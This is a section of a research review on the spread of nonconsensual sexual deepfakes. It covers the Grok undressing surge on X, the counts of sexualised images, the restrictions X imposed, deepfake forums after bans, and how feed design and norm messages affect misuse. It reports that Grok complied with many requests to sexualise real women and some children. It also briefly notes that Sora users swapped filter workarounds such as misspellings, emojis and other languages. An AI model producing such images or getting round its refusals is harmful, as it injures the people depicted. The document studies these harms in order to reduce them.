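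| 11–12 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom, the British media regulator, opens an investigation |
| 14 January | X says the bot will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, whoever asks; California's attorney general opens an investigation |

The European Commission later opened a formal investigation of X under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks of their own services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok as a risk. According to Vergnolle, the investigation was still unresolved on 3 December 2026, the same week that an EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

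### What the counts measure

The most quoted figures come from Conger and colleagues at the New York Times, who used data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's New Year's Eve posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, about a fourteenfold rise. Both totals include images of every kind, so they measure overall use of the tool rather than misuse.

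The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, each estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1–7 January | A random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| Who had to be in them | A woman | A woman, man or child |
| Method | One AI model looked for women and another judged whether the image was sexual; staff then checked a selection | AI-assisted analysis looked for sexual positions, underwear or swimwear, and fluids meant to look sexual |
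| Share sexualised | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million in nine days | 3 million in eleven days |

The two shares are compatible because the CCDH's definition covers more people and the New York Times chose a deliberately cautious estimate. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample and scaled up to a total of 4.6 million images. With so many images in the sample, chance would typically move the 65% by less than one percentage point. The CCDH's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it rests on 101 images. A rough calculation gives a range of 19,000 to 28,000 from chance alone, before allowing for mistakes about age.

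In a third count, the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images that Grok posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and classed about 6,700 an hour as sexually suggestive or nudifying, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is about 160,000 a day, compared with a daily average of 200,000 in the New York Times' estimate and 270,000 in the CCDH's.

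None of the three counts measured consent, so they can't show how many of the images were sexual deepfakes as defined here. Some women asked for sexualised pictures of themselves. Indicator's *Grok’s mass undressing event isn’t an aberration. It’s the new normal* reports that by the second week of January, adult content creators trying to benefit from the attention seemed to be responsible for a sizable part of the visible content. The counts also leave out pictures that humiliate someone without sexualising them.

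It is also unclear whether the share of sexualised images rose with the total number of images. Bouchaud examined 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. But the number of images rose so steeply on 31 December that most of the sample could come from its last two days. If the share was already about half before Musk's posts, sexualised images increased by about the same factor as all images, but if it was lower, they increased by a larger one.

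### Did people join in because they saw others?

The trend seems to have begun partly through imitation. *Grok and the Rise of Nonconsensual Image Manipulation* (2025), a blog post by Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting altered images, traces it to adult content creators who had Grok sexualise their own pictures as marketing. Almost immediately, other users were asking for similar pictures of women who hadn't consented. This is consistent with people learning what a tool can do from a harmless demonstration. Musk's bikini picture, which showed only himself, was another harmless demonstration and had a far larger audience.

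People also built on one another's requests. According to Zeale, Copyleaks found that one user's request in a thread would prompt others to go further, which it called "collaboration and competition". CIR's *Grok’d* analysed 1,625 requests from a single hour on 7 January and found that more than half contained similar or repeated language. Users may have copied each other, but CIR had searched for particular keywords, which would make the requests it found more alike. A few accounts repeatedly posting the same request would also increase the similarity.

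The most obvious rival explanation for the surge is the new editing feature, which arrived on 24 December and was available for seven of the nine days in the low baseline. If the feature alone had caused the surge, the number of images should have jumped a week earlier. But users may have taken several days to notice it, especially over Christmas, so the timing doesn't rule this explanation out.

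Free access can't explain the timing either, because the image tools on X had been free, within daily limits, since their introduction, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). But it does help explain the scale. AI Forensics found that verified users, a group that includes paying subscribers, made only 22% of the images before the paywall. Many of the others might never have tried the tool if they had needed a subscription.

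Weak safeguards also mattered. AI Forensics found that simple requests were enough. In May 2025, the bot was already posting altered photos in public threads, but this doesn't seem to have led to a surge on anything like the same scale, and the bot soon began to refuse. Visibility alone was evidently not enough. The safeguards could also have changed shortly before the later surge. Indicator cites a CNN report that Musk had complained at a meeting about the restrictions on Grok's image tools, though this doesn't establish that anyone then loosened them.

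Musk's posts fit the timing best. Conger and colleagues report that interest in the image tools "exploded" on the day he posted. Because Musk owns X, users could take the posts, and the laughing emoji two days later, as signs of what the platform would tolerate. But Harrison Dupré dates the start of the rapid growth to 28 December, and a single date isn't enough to separate Musk's influence from that of other events that week.

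Endorsement is also hard to separate from visibility, because Musk endorsed the tool by using it in public. The distinction matters for whether this was a norm cascade, since a post with an enormous audience can cause a one-day jump in requests even if the people who copy Musk influence no one else. To establish a cascade, researchers would have to show that ordinary users' requests led to further requests.

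News coverage came too late to start the surge. Copyleaks published its warning on 31 December, and Reuters counted requests on 2 January, when the trend was well under way. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Reuters found 102 attempts to put people in bikinis within ten minutes. Such coverage may have kept the surge going by informing people who had never seen the pictures that Grok would make them. That would also be an effect of visible misuse, but hiding the pictures on X would not have prevented it.

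The disappearance of the Media tab on 1 January is a small test of whether people were getting the idea mainly from that gallery. If they were, requests should have fallen soon afterwards, but Oh counted 6,700 images an hour four days later. The test is weak because the pictures still appeared in replies, and few people may ever have opened the tab.

X could answer the question much better with its own records. For example, among people who hadn't yet misused the bot, it could compare those whose feeds happened to contain altered photos with similar people whose feeds didn't. The comparison would be most convincing if chance had decided who saw the photos. Outsiders can't do this analysis. Fontana and colleagues asked X for data on Grok in late 2025, under a Digital Services Act provision for researchers, and X refused.

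The evidence suggests that a free tool with weak safeguards made the surge possible, and that Musk's posts were the most likely trigger. Experiments on other kinds of rule-breaking show that bad examples can influence people, so seeing ordinary users make these images probably drew in more people. But nobody knows whether imitation accounts for a tenth of the images or most of them.

### The backlash

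People who saw the trend also saw others condemn it. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who demanded on 5 January that a sexualised picture of her be deleted, writing that she had never given permission. PetaPixel's *Sickening Photo Trend on X Sees Women’s Clothing Being Removed by Grok* (2026) reports that the rapper Iggy Azalea wanted Grok gone and that the Indian politician Priyanka Chaturvedi wrote to her government about it. The disapproval didn't stop the trend, since Oh was still counting thousands of images an hour on 5 and 6 January. It may still have deterred some people, because the counts include only pictures that users requested and received, and so would miss any requests that people decided against making.

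Other signs suggested that misuse was safe or even welcome. Many victims told Fortune (2026) or other outlets that X had not answered their reports and that the images were still up. When one woman complained about a picture of herself in a bikini, X found no violation of its terms of service, according to esports.gg. CIR saw several users excuse the misuse by asking why a victim had posted a photo of herself, which shifts blame to the victim. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images. Indicator counted at least 30 posts celebrating Grok that Musk wrote or shared on 7 and 8 January.

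So onlookers had evidence both that people disapproved of misuse and that users were getting away with it. If injunctive norms work mainly through the people whose opinions a user cares about, a politician's anger may have influenced him less than laughing replies from accounts he followed. The counts can't test this because they don't measure what users thought of the people who objected.

The backlash had a clearer effect on the tool than on its users. Some people who already made sexual deepfakes expected this. Indicator quotes one on Telegram who complained that too many people were using Grok under women's posts, which would ruin it, and that they should keep to private groups. Within days, X had restricted the bot. Public misuse may therefore encourage newcomers while also leading companies and governments to make misuse harder for everyone. People who want to keep misusing a tool have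 a reason to hide it even if they feel no shame.

### What the restrictions changed

The paywall of 8–9 January significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, and AI Forensics found that verified users made virtually all of those that came afterwards. If verified users had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, the total would have fallen by 78%. A large drop could therefore have happened without anyone becoming less willing to misuse the bot.

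The paywall also changed several things at once. It charged users, left fewer new pictures for others to see and copy, and tied requests to billing details, which CIR notes makes people easier to trace and hold accountable. A fall in misuse could come from the price, the loss of examples or the fear of being identified, and the totals would look the same in each case.

The second restriction also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire dropped from around half in late December to below 10% by 13–14 January. X announced the restriction on 14 January, so much of the drop may have come earlier. Perhaps X had already tightened its safeguards, or paying users were asking for different things. The announced limits had gaps at first, as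 Matthews (2026) reported that free users could still edit images on X on the afternoon of 15 January.

Neither measure applied to Grok's separate app and website, where people could go on making sexual images of real people in private. Some of what they made there was more explicit than anything the bot posted on X. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content involved nudity or sexual activity. The finding doesn't show that private misuse increased after the paywall, and the sample may heavily overrepresent users who make such images.

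This gap makes it hard to know how much misuse X prevented and how much moved elsewhere (displacement). A user who mainly wanted a sexual image of a particular woman could still get it from the private tool and post it on X himself, but one who had joined in because everyone in the thread was doing it had less reason to switch. The private tool should therefore have gained few new misusers after 9 January if visibility was the main cause, and many if most people just wanted the images. xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, could check this in its records but has not published the figures.

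X made the public tool harder to use and left the private one available. The outcome can show that restricting access to a tool reduces public misuse, but not how much of that misuse depended on an audience or on others' examples. X would have tested the effect of visibility better by hiding the pictures while leaving the public tool unchanged.

### Who was still asking in February and March

The trend did not disappear after X restricted the bot. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million conversations by using ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times between 19 February and 27 March. Grok generated an image in 2.5% of these conversations, whereas at least a quarter of the posts mentioning the bot in late December had asked for one. The first figure counts finished images and the second counts requests, but they suggest that making images had become a much smaller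 part of Grok's public use.

The researchers could still retrieve the pictures from 50,041 of the conversations with images. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as cases where a user explicitly asked for intimate imagery of a real person and Grok complied. One researcher reviewed all the flagged cases and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks, with no single spike.

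The difference between 65% of images and 3% doesn't show that misuse fell, because the CCDH counted any picture of a person in swimwear, while Fontana and colleagues counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions and say they can't tell whether the rate rose or fell. The AI Forensics figures are better evidence of a decline because they compare the share of people in minimal attire at two points in time.

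Misuse was also concentrated in a few accounts. The confirmed cases involved 839 users, or 4.2% of those who had Grok make an image.

| Users | Number of users | Confirmed cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confirmed case each | 669 | 669 | 43.8% |
| Two or more | 170 | 857 | 56.2% |
| The nine most active, who are among the 170 | 9 | 309 | 20.3% |

The true concentration may be even greater. Fontana and colleagues saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so some of the 669 users with one confirmed case probably made other requests outside the sample. CIR also noticed prolific accounts during the January surge but didn't publish their share of the total.

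The 170 repeat requesters don't fit the idea that each person joined in after seeing others do it, since after their first request they already knew that the tool worked. The people who asked once are more likely to have been copying something they saw. But Fontana and colleagues had no record of what users had seen beforehand, so they can't show that imitation was more common in either group.

The other 96% of users who had Grok make an image had no confirmed case, although the undressing trend had been international news a few weeks earlier. This is only weak evidence that most people would never join in, however much misuse they see. Fontana and colleagues left out requests that Grok refused, and by then few people could use the bot's image tools without paying, so some users who were willing to misuse Grok may have tried and failed, or used the private app instead.

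The concentration suggests that X could prevent many cases by acting against individual accounts. If it had blocked each user after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases in the sample, or 45%, provided that none of them opened a new account. Blocking would not have prevented the other 55%, which were users' first confirmed cases.

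## Deepfake forums after bans and closures

Almost everyone who sees sexual deepfakes on a deepfake forum has gone looking for them, whereas people on X could come across them in the replies under a stranger's photo. Closing such a forum might stop its members from making more deepfakes, or it might keep curious people from joining. Researchers have learned far more about the effect on existing members than about the effect on people who might have joined.

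The best-known forum was MrDeepFakes, a video site with a discussion board and a marketplace. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, counted 42,986 videos there in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views. By comparison, Grok posted 1.8 million sexualised images in nine days. The forum had about 611,000 user profiles, but only 1,880 people had uploaded the videos. Most members evidently watched without uploading anything, though some may have made deepfakes and kept them private.

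### Praise, status and help

On 4chan, an anonymous message board, users post photos of women and ask others to digitally undress the women. Oehmig (2026), in *High risk, small platforms*, analysed 7,616 posts from December 2025 to March 2026 that matched keywords such as "deepfake". About 38% contained wording typical of a request. Posters called the people who make the images "wizards", and some offered "praise and adoration" in return for a picture. In ISD's *4chan as origin point for dissemination of non consensual intimate imagery*, Oehmig guesses that praise is one reason creators make the images. But people tend to flatter anyone who can do them a favour, so the offers alone don't show how much creators care about praise.

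In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida used software to label a larger set of posts, 282,154 comments from 4chan threads about making sexual deepfakes. Praise outnumbered criticism by nearly six to one, although the labels are rough and some of the criticism may have concerned the quality of the images.

Asking for an image seldom worked. The software detected replies fulfilling only 62 of 17,702 requests (0.4%), though it may have missed some, and users of another 4chan board seem to have fulfilled requests more often. Posts that shared guides or files got a response 66% of the time, compared with 42% for requests. People who only ask therefore have a reason to learn to make the images themselves.

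Among 391 users who posted under a name, Medeiros and colleagues found 71 who began posting images after first taking part in other ways, usually by chatting. Of these, 40 (56%) had previously interacted with "educators", the researchers' term for people who share guides and answer questions. That fits the idea that people learn misuse from others, but there is no matching figure for named users who never posted an image. People who have already decided to make deepfakes would also be likely to ask for help. Some of the 71 may not have been beginners, because someone who had made deepfakes for years would count as new if they chatted before posting an image during the study.

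Some of the apparent enthusiasm for nudifiers on Reddit is advertising. In six Reddit communities devoted to AI-generated sexual content, 1,543 users mentioned a commercial nudifier, and two-thirds of them also posted a referral link, which can earn the poster credits. A reader could easily mistake these posts for a sign that many people use and recommend the service. Mentions of the most discussed nudifier fell sharply after the company changed its terms in October 2025 to let it cancel rewards.

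### Rules and objections inside the forum

MrDeepFakes officially allowed deepfakes only of celebrities with a minimum number of social media followers. Han and colleagues checked the 1,942 people who appeared most often and found that 271 (14%) did not meet the minimum, including 29 with no online presence at all. The site also banned scenes of rape, abuse and humiliation, but a search for related terms found 1,017 videos. New members could see from the videos left up that moderators seldom enforced the rules.

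Han and colleagues also analysed 263 requests from people offering to pay for a video. Besides sexual gratification and power, some buyers were motivated by the idea that a commissioned video was a contribution to the community, which the researchers hadn't seen in earlier work on online abuse. Such a buyer may also want other members' approval.

Not all members approved of the site's purpose. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, read 148 discussion threads and found a vocal group who thought it was wrong to make sexual deepfakes without consent. Others replied that nobody was physically hurt, that people had been pasting faces onto bodies for decades, or that they themselves would be flattered to appear in one. Everyone who discussed using deepfakes for fraud opposed it. The forum therefore had injunctive norms, but they were much more tolerant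 of sexual deepfakes than the public's.

Outside disapproval seems to have had little influence. After other platforms banned deepfakes, many forum members came to distrust the platforms and the press, and saw MrDeepFakes as the only safe place left.

### After MrDeepFakes closed

On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. It also requires platforms to remove such images on request, though only since May 2026. A week after the vote, MrDeepFakes closed for good. The site blamed the loss of a service provider it depended on, according to the CBS News article *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down*. Nobody has confirmed that the law was the reason.

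In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) treated the vote and the closure as a single shock and examined three other sites between November 2024 and September 2025. One was 4chan, where they sampled 1,000 opening posts from the Adult Requests board. Of these, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, and most seemed to concern private individuals such as girlfriends, coworkers and classmates. The researchers withheld the names of the other two sites to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a forum that shows its deepfake section only to registered users. Website B is an image board where users tag their own posts by category.

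Comparing activity before and after the shock would be misleading if the sites were already growing. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore used a method called synthetic control, which estimates what would have happened without the shock. For each deepfake category, they took a weighted average of other pornographic categories on the same site, with weights chosen so that the average closely matched the deepfake category before 28 April. If $Y_t$ is the number of posts in the deepfake category in week $t$, and $X_{jt}$ is the number in comparison category $j$, then

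estimated effect in week $t$ = $Y_t - \sum_j w_j X_{jt}$

where the weights $w_j$ are never negative and add up to 1.

To see whether chance could explain the result, they repeated the calculation for each comparison category as if the shock had affected that category instead. They then ranked the categories by how much worse the estimates fitted after 28 April than before. If the deepfake category ranks first out of 27, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037.

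| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly difference from the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, Adult Requests | Posts | +3,294 | 0.100 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 0.018 |
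| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 0.167 |

The published totals work out to roughly 10,000 posts a week on the Adult Requests board, 1,500 in Website A's deepfake section and 900 in Website B's AI-generated category.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mostly displaced deepfake activity rather than suppressing it. They add that the three sites were busier during the study than MrDeepFakes had been in its entire seven years. That comparison is loose, because their MrDeepFakes figures come from Han and colleagues, who collected them in late 2023, and the count of 1,880 contributors includes only people who uploaded videos.

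### Did people move, or were these sites growing anyway?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro inferred displacement from timing because they didn't follow individual users across sites. On Website A, activity began to exceed the estimate in mid-March, weeks before the vote and the closure. Users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to a British online safety deadline on 16 March, but they can't have been looking to replace a site that was still open. The average differences were similar when the researchers moved the start of the shock to 16 March.

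The 4chan result is also uncertain. The whole site was down from 14 to 25 April, so the period after the shock began just as users were returning. With only ten boards to rank, the test could not produce a p-value below 0.10, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

On Website B, posts increased in the "AI-generated" category, which can include pictures of people who don't exist. The "fakes" category, for images altered to look like someone else, is closer to sexual deepfakes and showed no clear change. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that users may have started avoiding the "fakes" label.

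AI image tools were also changing quickly. If a better one had appeared that spring, deepfake categories would have grown faster than ordinary pornography, and the difference would have looked like an effect of the shock. The study is good evidence that the law and the closure didn't cause a collapse in deepfake activity on these sites, but weaker evidence that they caused the growth.

Users' comments suggest why the law may have deterred few of them. Medeiros and colleagues describe a 4chan user who asked in October 2025 whether anyone had been arrested. Another user replied that nobody had, and that people posted celebrity deepfakes every day. Someone reading that exchange would conclude that making deepfakes was common and safe. In the University of Florida's *Tracing the online networks behind AI-generated nude images* (2026), Medeiros says the 4chan community was not deterred. But the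 team's data begin three weeks after the law was enacted, so they can't show how many people had already stopped. Some long-standing members moved their more extreme images to private groups, citing the law as a reason. The law therefore seems to have made some misuse less visible without ending it.

4chan's Adult Requests board closed in May 2026. According to Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn*, discussion of AI image-making on the site's Technology board rose in late June and spiked in early August. Open Measures attributes the increase partly to people who wanted to make sexual deepfakes. However, many of the posts had innocent purposes, and if users had simply moved from one board to the other, the increase would probably have come sooner than several weeks after the closure.

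### Reddit's bans of 2015 and 2018

Reddit banned its main deepfakes community in February 2018, when the community had more than 90,000 users (Farokhmanesh, 2018, *Deepfakes Are Disappearing From Parts of the Web*). MrDeepFakes opened eight days later. Timmerman and colleagues found that its forum averaged about 725 posts a month from January 2020 to August 2021, or 9.5% of the Reddit community's monthly peak. According to Han and colleagues, its rapid growth came after 2021, when public interest in deepfakes was rising generally.

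The ban looks fairly successful judging by MrDeepFakes' activity in 2020, but looks like a failure judging by the site's size in 2023. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the ban. Activity might have fallen anyway, since the Reddit community peaked when deepfakes were new and in the news. Some members also went to places that Timmerman and colleagues didn't count. One MrDeepFakes member thought the press had helped the community grow, writing that "it was BECAUSE of the media 100.000 people tuned in". If so, curious people learned where to find deepfakes from news reports condemning them.

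Users also had fewer alternatives in 2018. Timmerman and colleagues know of no other deepfake forum with much activity while the Reddit community existed, so its members had to start again. By 2025, large forums with deepfake sections were already open, which may be why activity there didn't dip after MrDeepFakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed the sites for only five months after the closure, which is too short to detect a slow decline or recovery.

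Reddit's bans of several hateful communities in 2015 had a more encouraging result. Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2017), cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, found that users who stayed on Reddit used less hate speech afterwards. The finding is compatible with displacement, because a ban can improve behaviour on one site while the people who leave carry on elsewhere. The users who stayed were also posting among people less likely to approve of hate speech. Deepfake makers who move to another deepfake forum still have an approving audience, and they can make the images without one.

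### Posts can rise while fewer people start

Suppose 1,000 regulars post two deepfakes each and 200 beginners post one each in the month before a forum closes, or 2,200 in total. In the month after, 900 regulars move to a more obscure forum and post three each, while only 50 beginners find it and post one each. The total rises by a quarter to 2,750, although the number of beginners falls by three-quarters.

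The closure of MrDeepFakes in 2025 could have kept many casual onlookers from seeing this misuse while leaving committed members among people who approve of what they do. The site had been easy to find. It was the top search result for celebrity sexual deepfakes, according to a passage from Han and colleagues that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro quote. Timmerman and colleagues found that more than half of a sample of 30 deepfake tutorials on YouTube linked to software pages that directed people to MrDeepFakes for help. Someone who is merely curious may be less likely to register for Website A's hidden section.

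Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that the audience probably grew even more than the number of contributors. That doesn't necessarily follow, since regulars can post more for fewer viewers. But audiences can also move to other sites. The researchers describe how two large sex advertising sites closed in 2018, soon after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Within months, offshore sites had more visitors as well as more advertisements.

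The figures for "newly active contributors" don't show whether people who had only watched deepfakes began posting them after the closure, because they include anyone who hadn't posted on the site for two months. Website A's extra 111 a week add up to about 2,550 over 23 weeks, more than the number of people Han and colleagues found uploading videos to MrDeepFakes. Some of the 2,550 could be the same people returning after a break, and others may have moved from elsewhere. But some could be former viewers posting their first deepfake, in which case the closure didn't stop every viewer from starting to post.

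Researchers could learn more from the date of each account's first post, especially if they matched usernames across sites to identify people who had moved, although a first post may not be a person's first deepfake. Nudifier companies' records would show whether the number of new customers fell after a forum closed and which sites had referred them. Repeated anonymous surveys could ask people when they first made a deepfake and what they had seen beforehand. Researchers could also study other closures, such as the 12 deepfake sites that Manhattan prosecutors took offline in September 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*).

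A partial block would be a better test than a complete closure. In June 2021, some MrDeepFakes members complained that their internet provider had blocked the site, while people on other connections could still reach it. Researchers could compare customers of a provider that blocks a deepfake forum with similar customers of one that doesn't, and count how many in each group visit a nudifier website for the first time. Committed members would probably get around the block, but people who were only curious might not bother.

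## Design choices: public outputs, social signals and early action

Many members of a deepfake forum already know how to make the images by the time it closes. The company behind an AI tool can act sooner because it decides who sees users' outputs, what users learn about one another, and when to intervene if misuse starts to grow. Researchers have tested messages about rules and norms in randomised experiments, but none of the experiments measured AI misuse. The case for hiding outputs or acting early depends more on theory, models and changes that companies made without a comparison group.

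### Public feeds, galleries and remix buttons

Any picture made with the image generator Midjourney can appear on a public Explore page, even one made in a private message to the company's bot. According to Midjourney's *Keeping Your Creations Private*, only subscribers to its Pro and Mega plans can hide their pictures on the website.

By contrast, OpenAI's video app Sora, launched in September 2025, added a video to its public feed only if the user chose to share it, according to *Creating with Sora safely* (OpenAI, 2026). *Depictions of Depression in Generative AI Video Models* (2026) describes that feed as a social network for AI videos, with likes, comments and remix tools. Users also choose whether to post to Vibes, Meta's video feed. Meta says that posted videos are public on both the Vibes and Meta AI apps, and that other people can remix them and share the results.

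A private default protects people only if they understand it. Meta AI kept chats private unless users chose to share them, but Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'* reports that many users shared theirs without realising the public could read them. One person added "keep this private" to posts that were already public. Meta then added a warning.

For someone who has never misused a tool, a remix button could matter more than a count of likes because it provides a method. On Meta's Vibes, a user can start from another person's video and type what to change. Meta then notifies the maker of the original. If the original shows a real person who never consented, the maker learns that others are copying the idea, but the person shown gets no notice.

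Sora let people register their face and voice as a "character", see every video that used it, including other users' unshared drafts, and delete any they disliked. Potential victims could therefore discover misuse before many people saw it, but the feature did not help anyone who had never registered.

Companies changed these services several times in 2025 and 2026, mostly altering what the tools would make rather than who could see the results. OpenAI tightened Sora's rules on historical figures in October 2025 after complaints from Martin Luther King Jr.'s family, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). In March 2026 it described a new option that let users make videos from photos of friends and family if they attested to having consent. A day later it announced that Sora would close. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the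 plug on Sora* (2026) describes growing concern about nonconsensual images, but OpenAI said it wanted to narrow its focus and its use of computing resources, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure is therefore poor evidence that a public feed made misuse unmanageable. X's restrictions on Grok are also a poor test, because X changed several things at once.

No published test appears to isolate the effect of making AI outputs public. The nearest evidence is the browser experiment in which hiding toxic posts from Twitter users made their own posts somewhat less toxic. A company could run a much better test on its own service. It could hide other people's altered photos from a random half of users to see whether examples encourage misuse, and separately make the pictures created by a random half of users private to see whether having an audience encourages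 it.

Comments can spread misuse even where filters keep the worst content out of a feed. *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025) found that some Sora users publicly commented with ways around the app's filters, such as misspellings, emojis and other languages. People who read these comments can learn how to get past a refusal without seeing a harmful video.

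### What outsiders lose when misuse is hidden

Misuse is easier to count when it is public. Civitai, a platform where people share AI image models, lets users post requests called bounties and pay whoever best fulfils them. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. They confirmed that 323 asked for depictions of real people, 289 of them women, and classed 24 of the 323 as explicit.

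Civitai uses a notice on some of these requests to tell users that its rules allow only non-sexual pictures of real people. The notice was missing from 14% of the non-explicit requests and 42% of the explicit ones, though the latter were only 10 bounties. Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. If Civitai had kept its bounties private, outsiders who knew about the ban could not have seen that the requests continued.

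Other users could also object. When some questioned the ethics of one request, the poster replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Nobody could check this, but he had to answer a question he would never have faced in a private chat.

A company can also clean up what visitors see while doing little to limit what its tools can do. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) notes that Civitai's rules on real people focused on visible content such as example images, so people who uploaded add-on models for making deepfakes could keep the examples clean and hint at the purpose in other ways. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) found that 33,804 of 221,304 items on Civitai, about 15%, were add-ons built to reproduce a real person's likeness. Civitai extended its ban to the whole platform in May 2025, but users who had already downloaded the add-ons can still use them and share them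 privately.

Civitai also had a leaderboard for people who made celebrity models. Removing such a ranking would take away a public reward while still letting outsiders count the outputs, so it looks like a first step with fewer drawbacks than hiding the outputs. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of removing one.

A company that hides outputs could still give researchers and regulators samples and counts. X refused one such request for data on Grok, so voluntary access may not be enough. But publishing the counts may encourage misuse by telling people how common it is.

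### Posting the rules

In *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation*, Matias (2019) tested one of the simplest social signals, a statement of the rules. The 2016 experiment ran for 29 days on r/science, Reddit's science community, which had 13.5 million subscribers. A comment stating the rules appeared at the top of some discussions but not others. The moderators adjusted the site's code so that they couldn't tell which discussions had the comment, and software recorded whether they removed each newcomer's comment.

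Across 2,190 discussions, posting the rules made a newcomer's comment 8 percentage points more likely to comply, but it also increased the number of newcomer comments by 70%. Matias acknowledges that the total number of rule-breaking comments may therefore have increased. Moderators had been removing about 52% of newcomer comments. If posting the rules cut that share to 44%, every 100 newcomer comments would become 170, and removals would rise from 52 to about 75, an increase of more than 40%.

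It is also unclear whether anyone behaved better, because posting the rules may have attracted newcomers who would have followed them anyway. A university that puts its AI policy at the top of each assignment avoids part of this problem, because the number of students stays the same. Putting the policy there would also remove the excuse that the rule was unclear.

### When the average pulls people the wrong way

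Telling people what others do is riskier than telling them the rules. For *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), Schultz, Nolan and colleagues left messages on the doors of 290 households in San Marcos, California, comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. For a random half of the households, they also drew a happy face if the household had used less than average, or a sad face if it had used more.

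| Household | Message | Daily use before (kWh) | Daily use after (kWh) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

Schultz and colleagues concluded that the average draws people towards it from both sides, and that a sign of approval prevents this among those who were already doing well. The last change in the table was not statistically significant, but the other three were.

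Some of this could have happened without any message. A family that used little electricity because it was away for a week would use more the next week anyway. The fairest test compares low users who got the happy face with low users who didn't, because it was assigned at random. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests this difference was not statistically significant at first (0.65 kWh) and only just significant in the follow-up (0.88 kWh). Every household received a message, so the experiment can't show how low users would have behaved without one.

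An experiment on digital piracy comes closer to misuse. Whitman and Cox (2025), in *The rising tide of piracy*, asked 684 people to guess what share of people of their own age and gender had recently accessed content illegally. They then told 455 of them the real figure from a UK government survey. Two-thirds of this group had guessed too high. Participants also reported how often they had illegally accessed music and live sport in the past week and how often they intended to in the next.

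People who learned that piracy was rarer than they had thought did not plan to pirate less. Among those who learned that it was more common than they had thought, men planned to pirate more, but women showed no clear change. The estimated increase for men, compared with men who got no information, was 3.7 occasions a week based on the paper's predicted averages and 5.3 based on its regression coefficients.

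This striking result depends on about 45 men. The comparison also isn't fully randomized, because Whitman and Cox seem to have compared men who guessed too low with all the men in the control group, including those who guessed too high. People who pirate little tend to guess low and have more room to increase, so some of the gap might have appeared without the message. The researchers measured only intentions and did not correct for multiple comparisons.

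Both experiments nevertheless point to the same danger. Someone who warns that "many people are doing this" means to alarm the audience, but also tells them that the behaviour is common and that many people presumably get away with it. The warning does the most harm to people who had assumed the behaviour was rare. For example, an office worker who has been following the rules may start using banned AI tools after reading in a newspaper that most office workers secretly do.

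### When most people really don't

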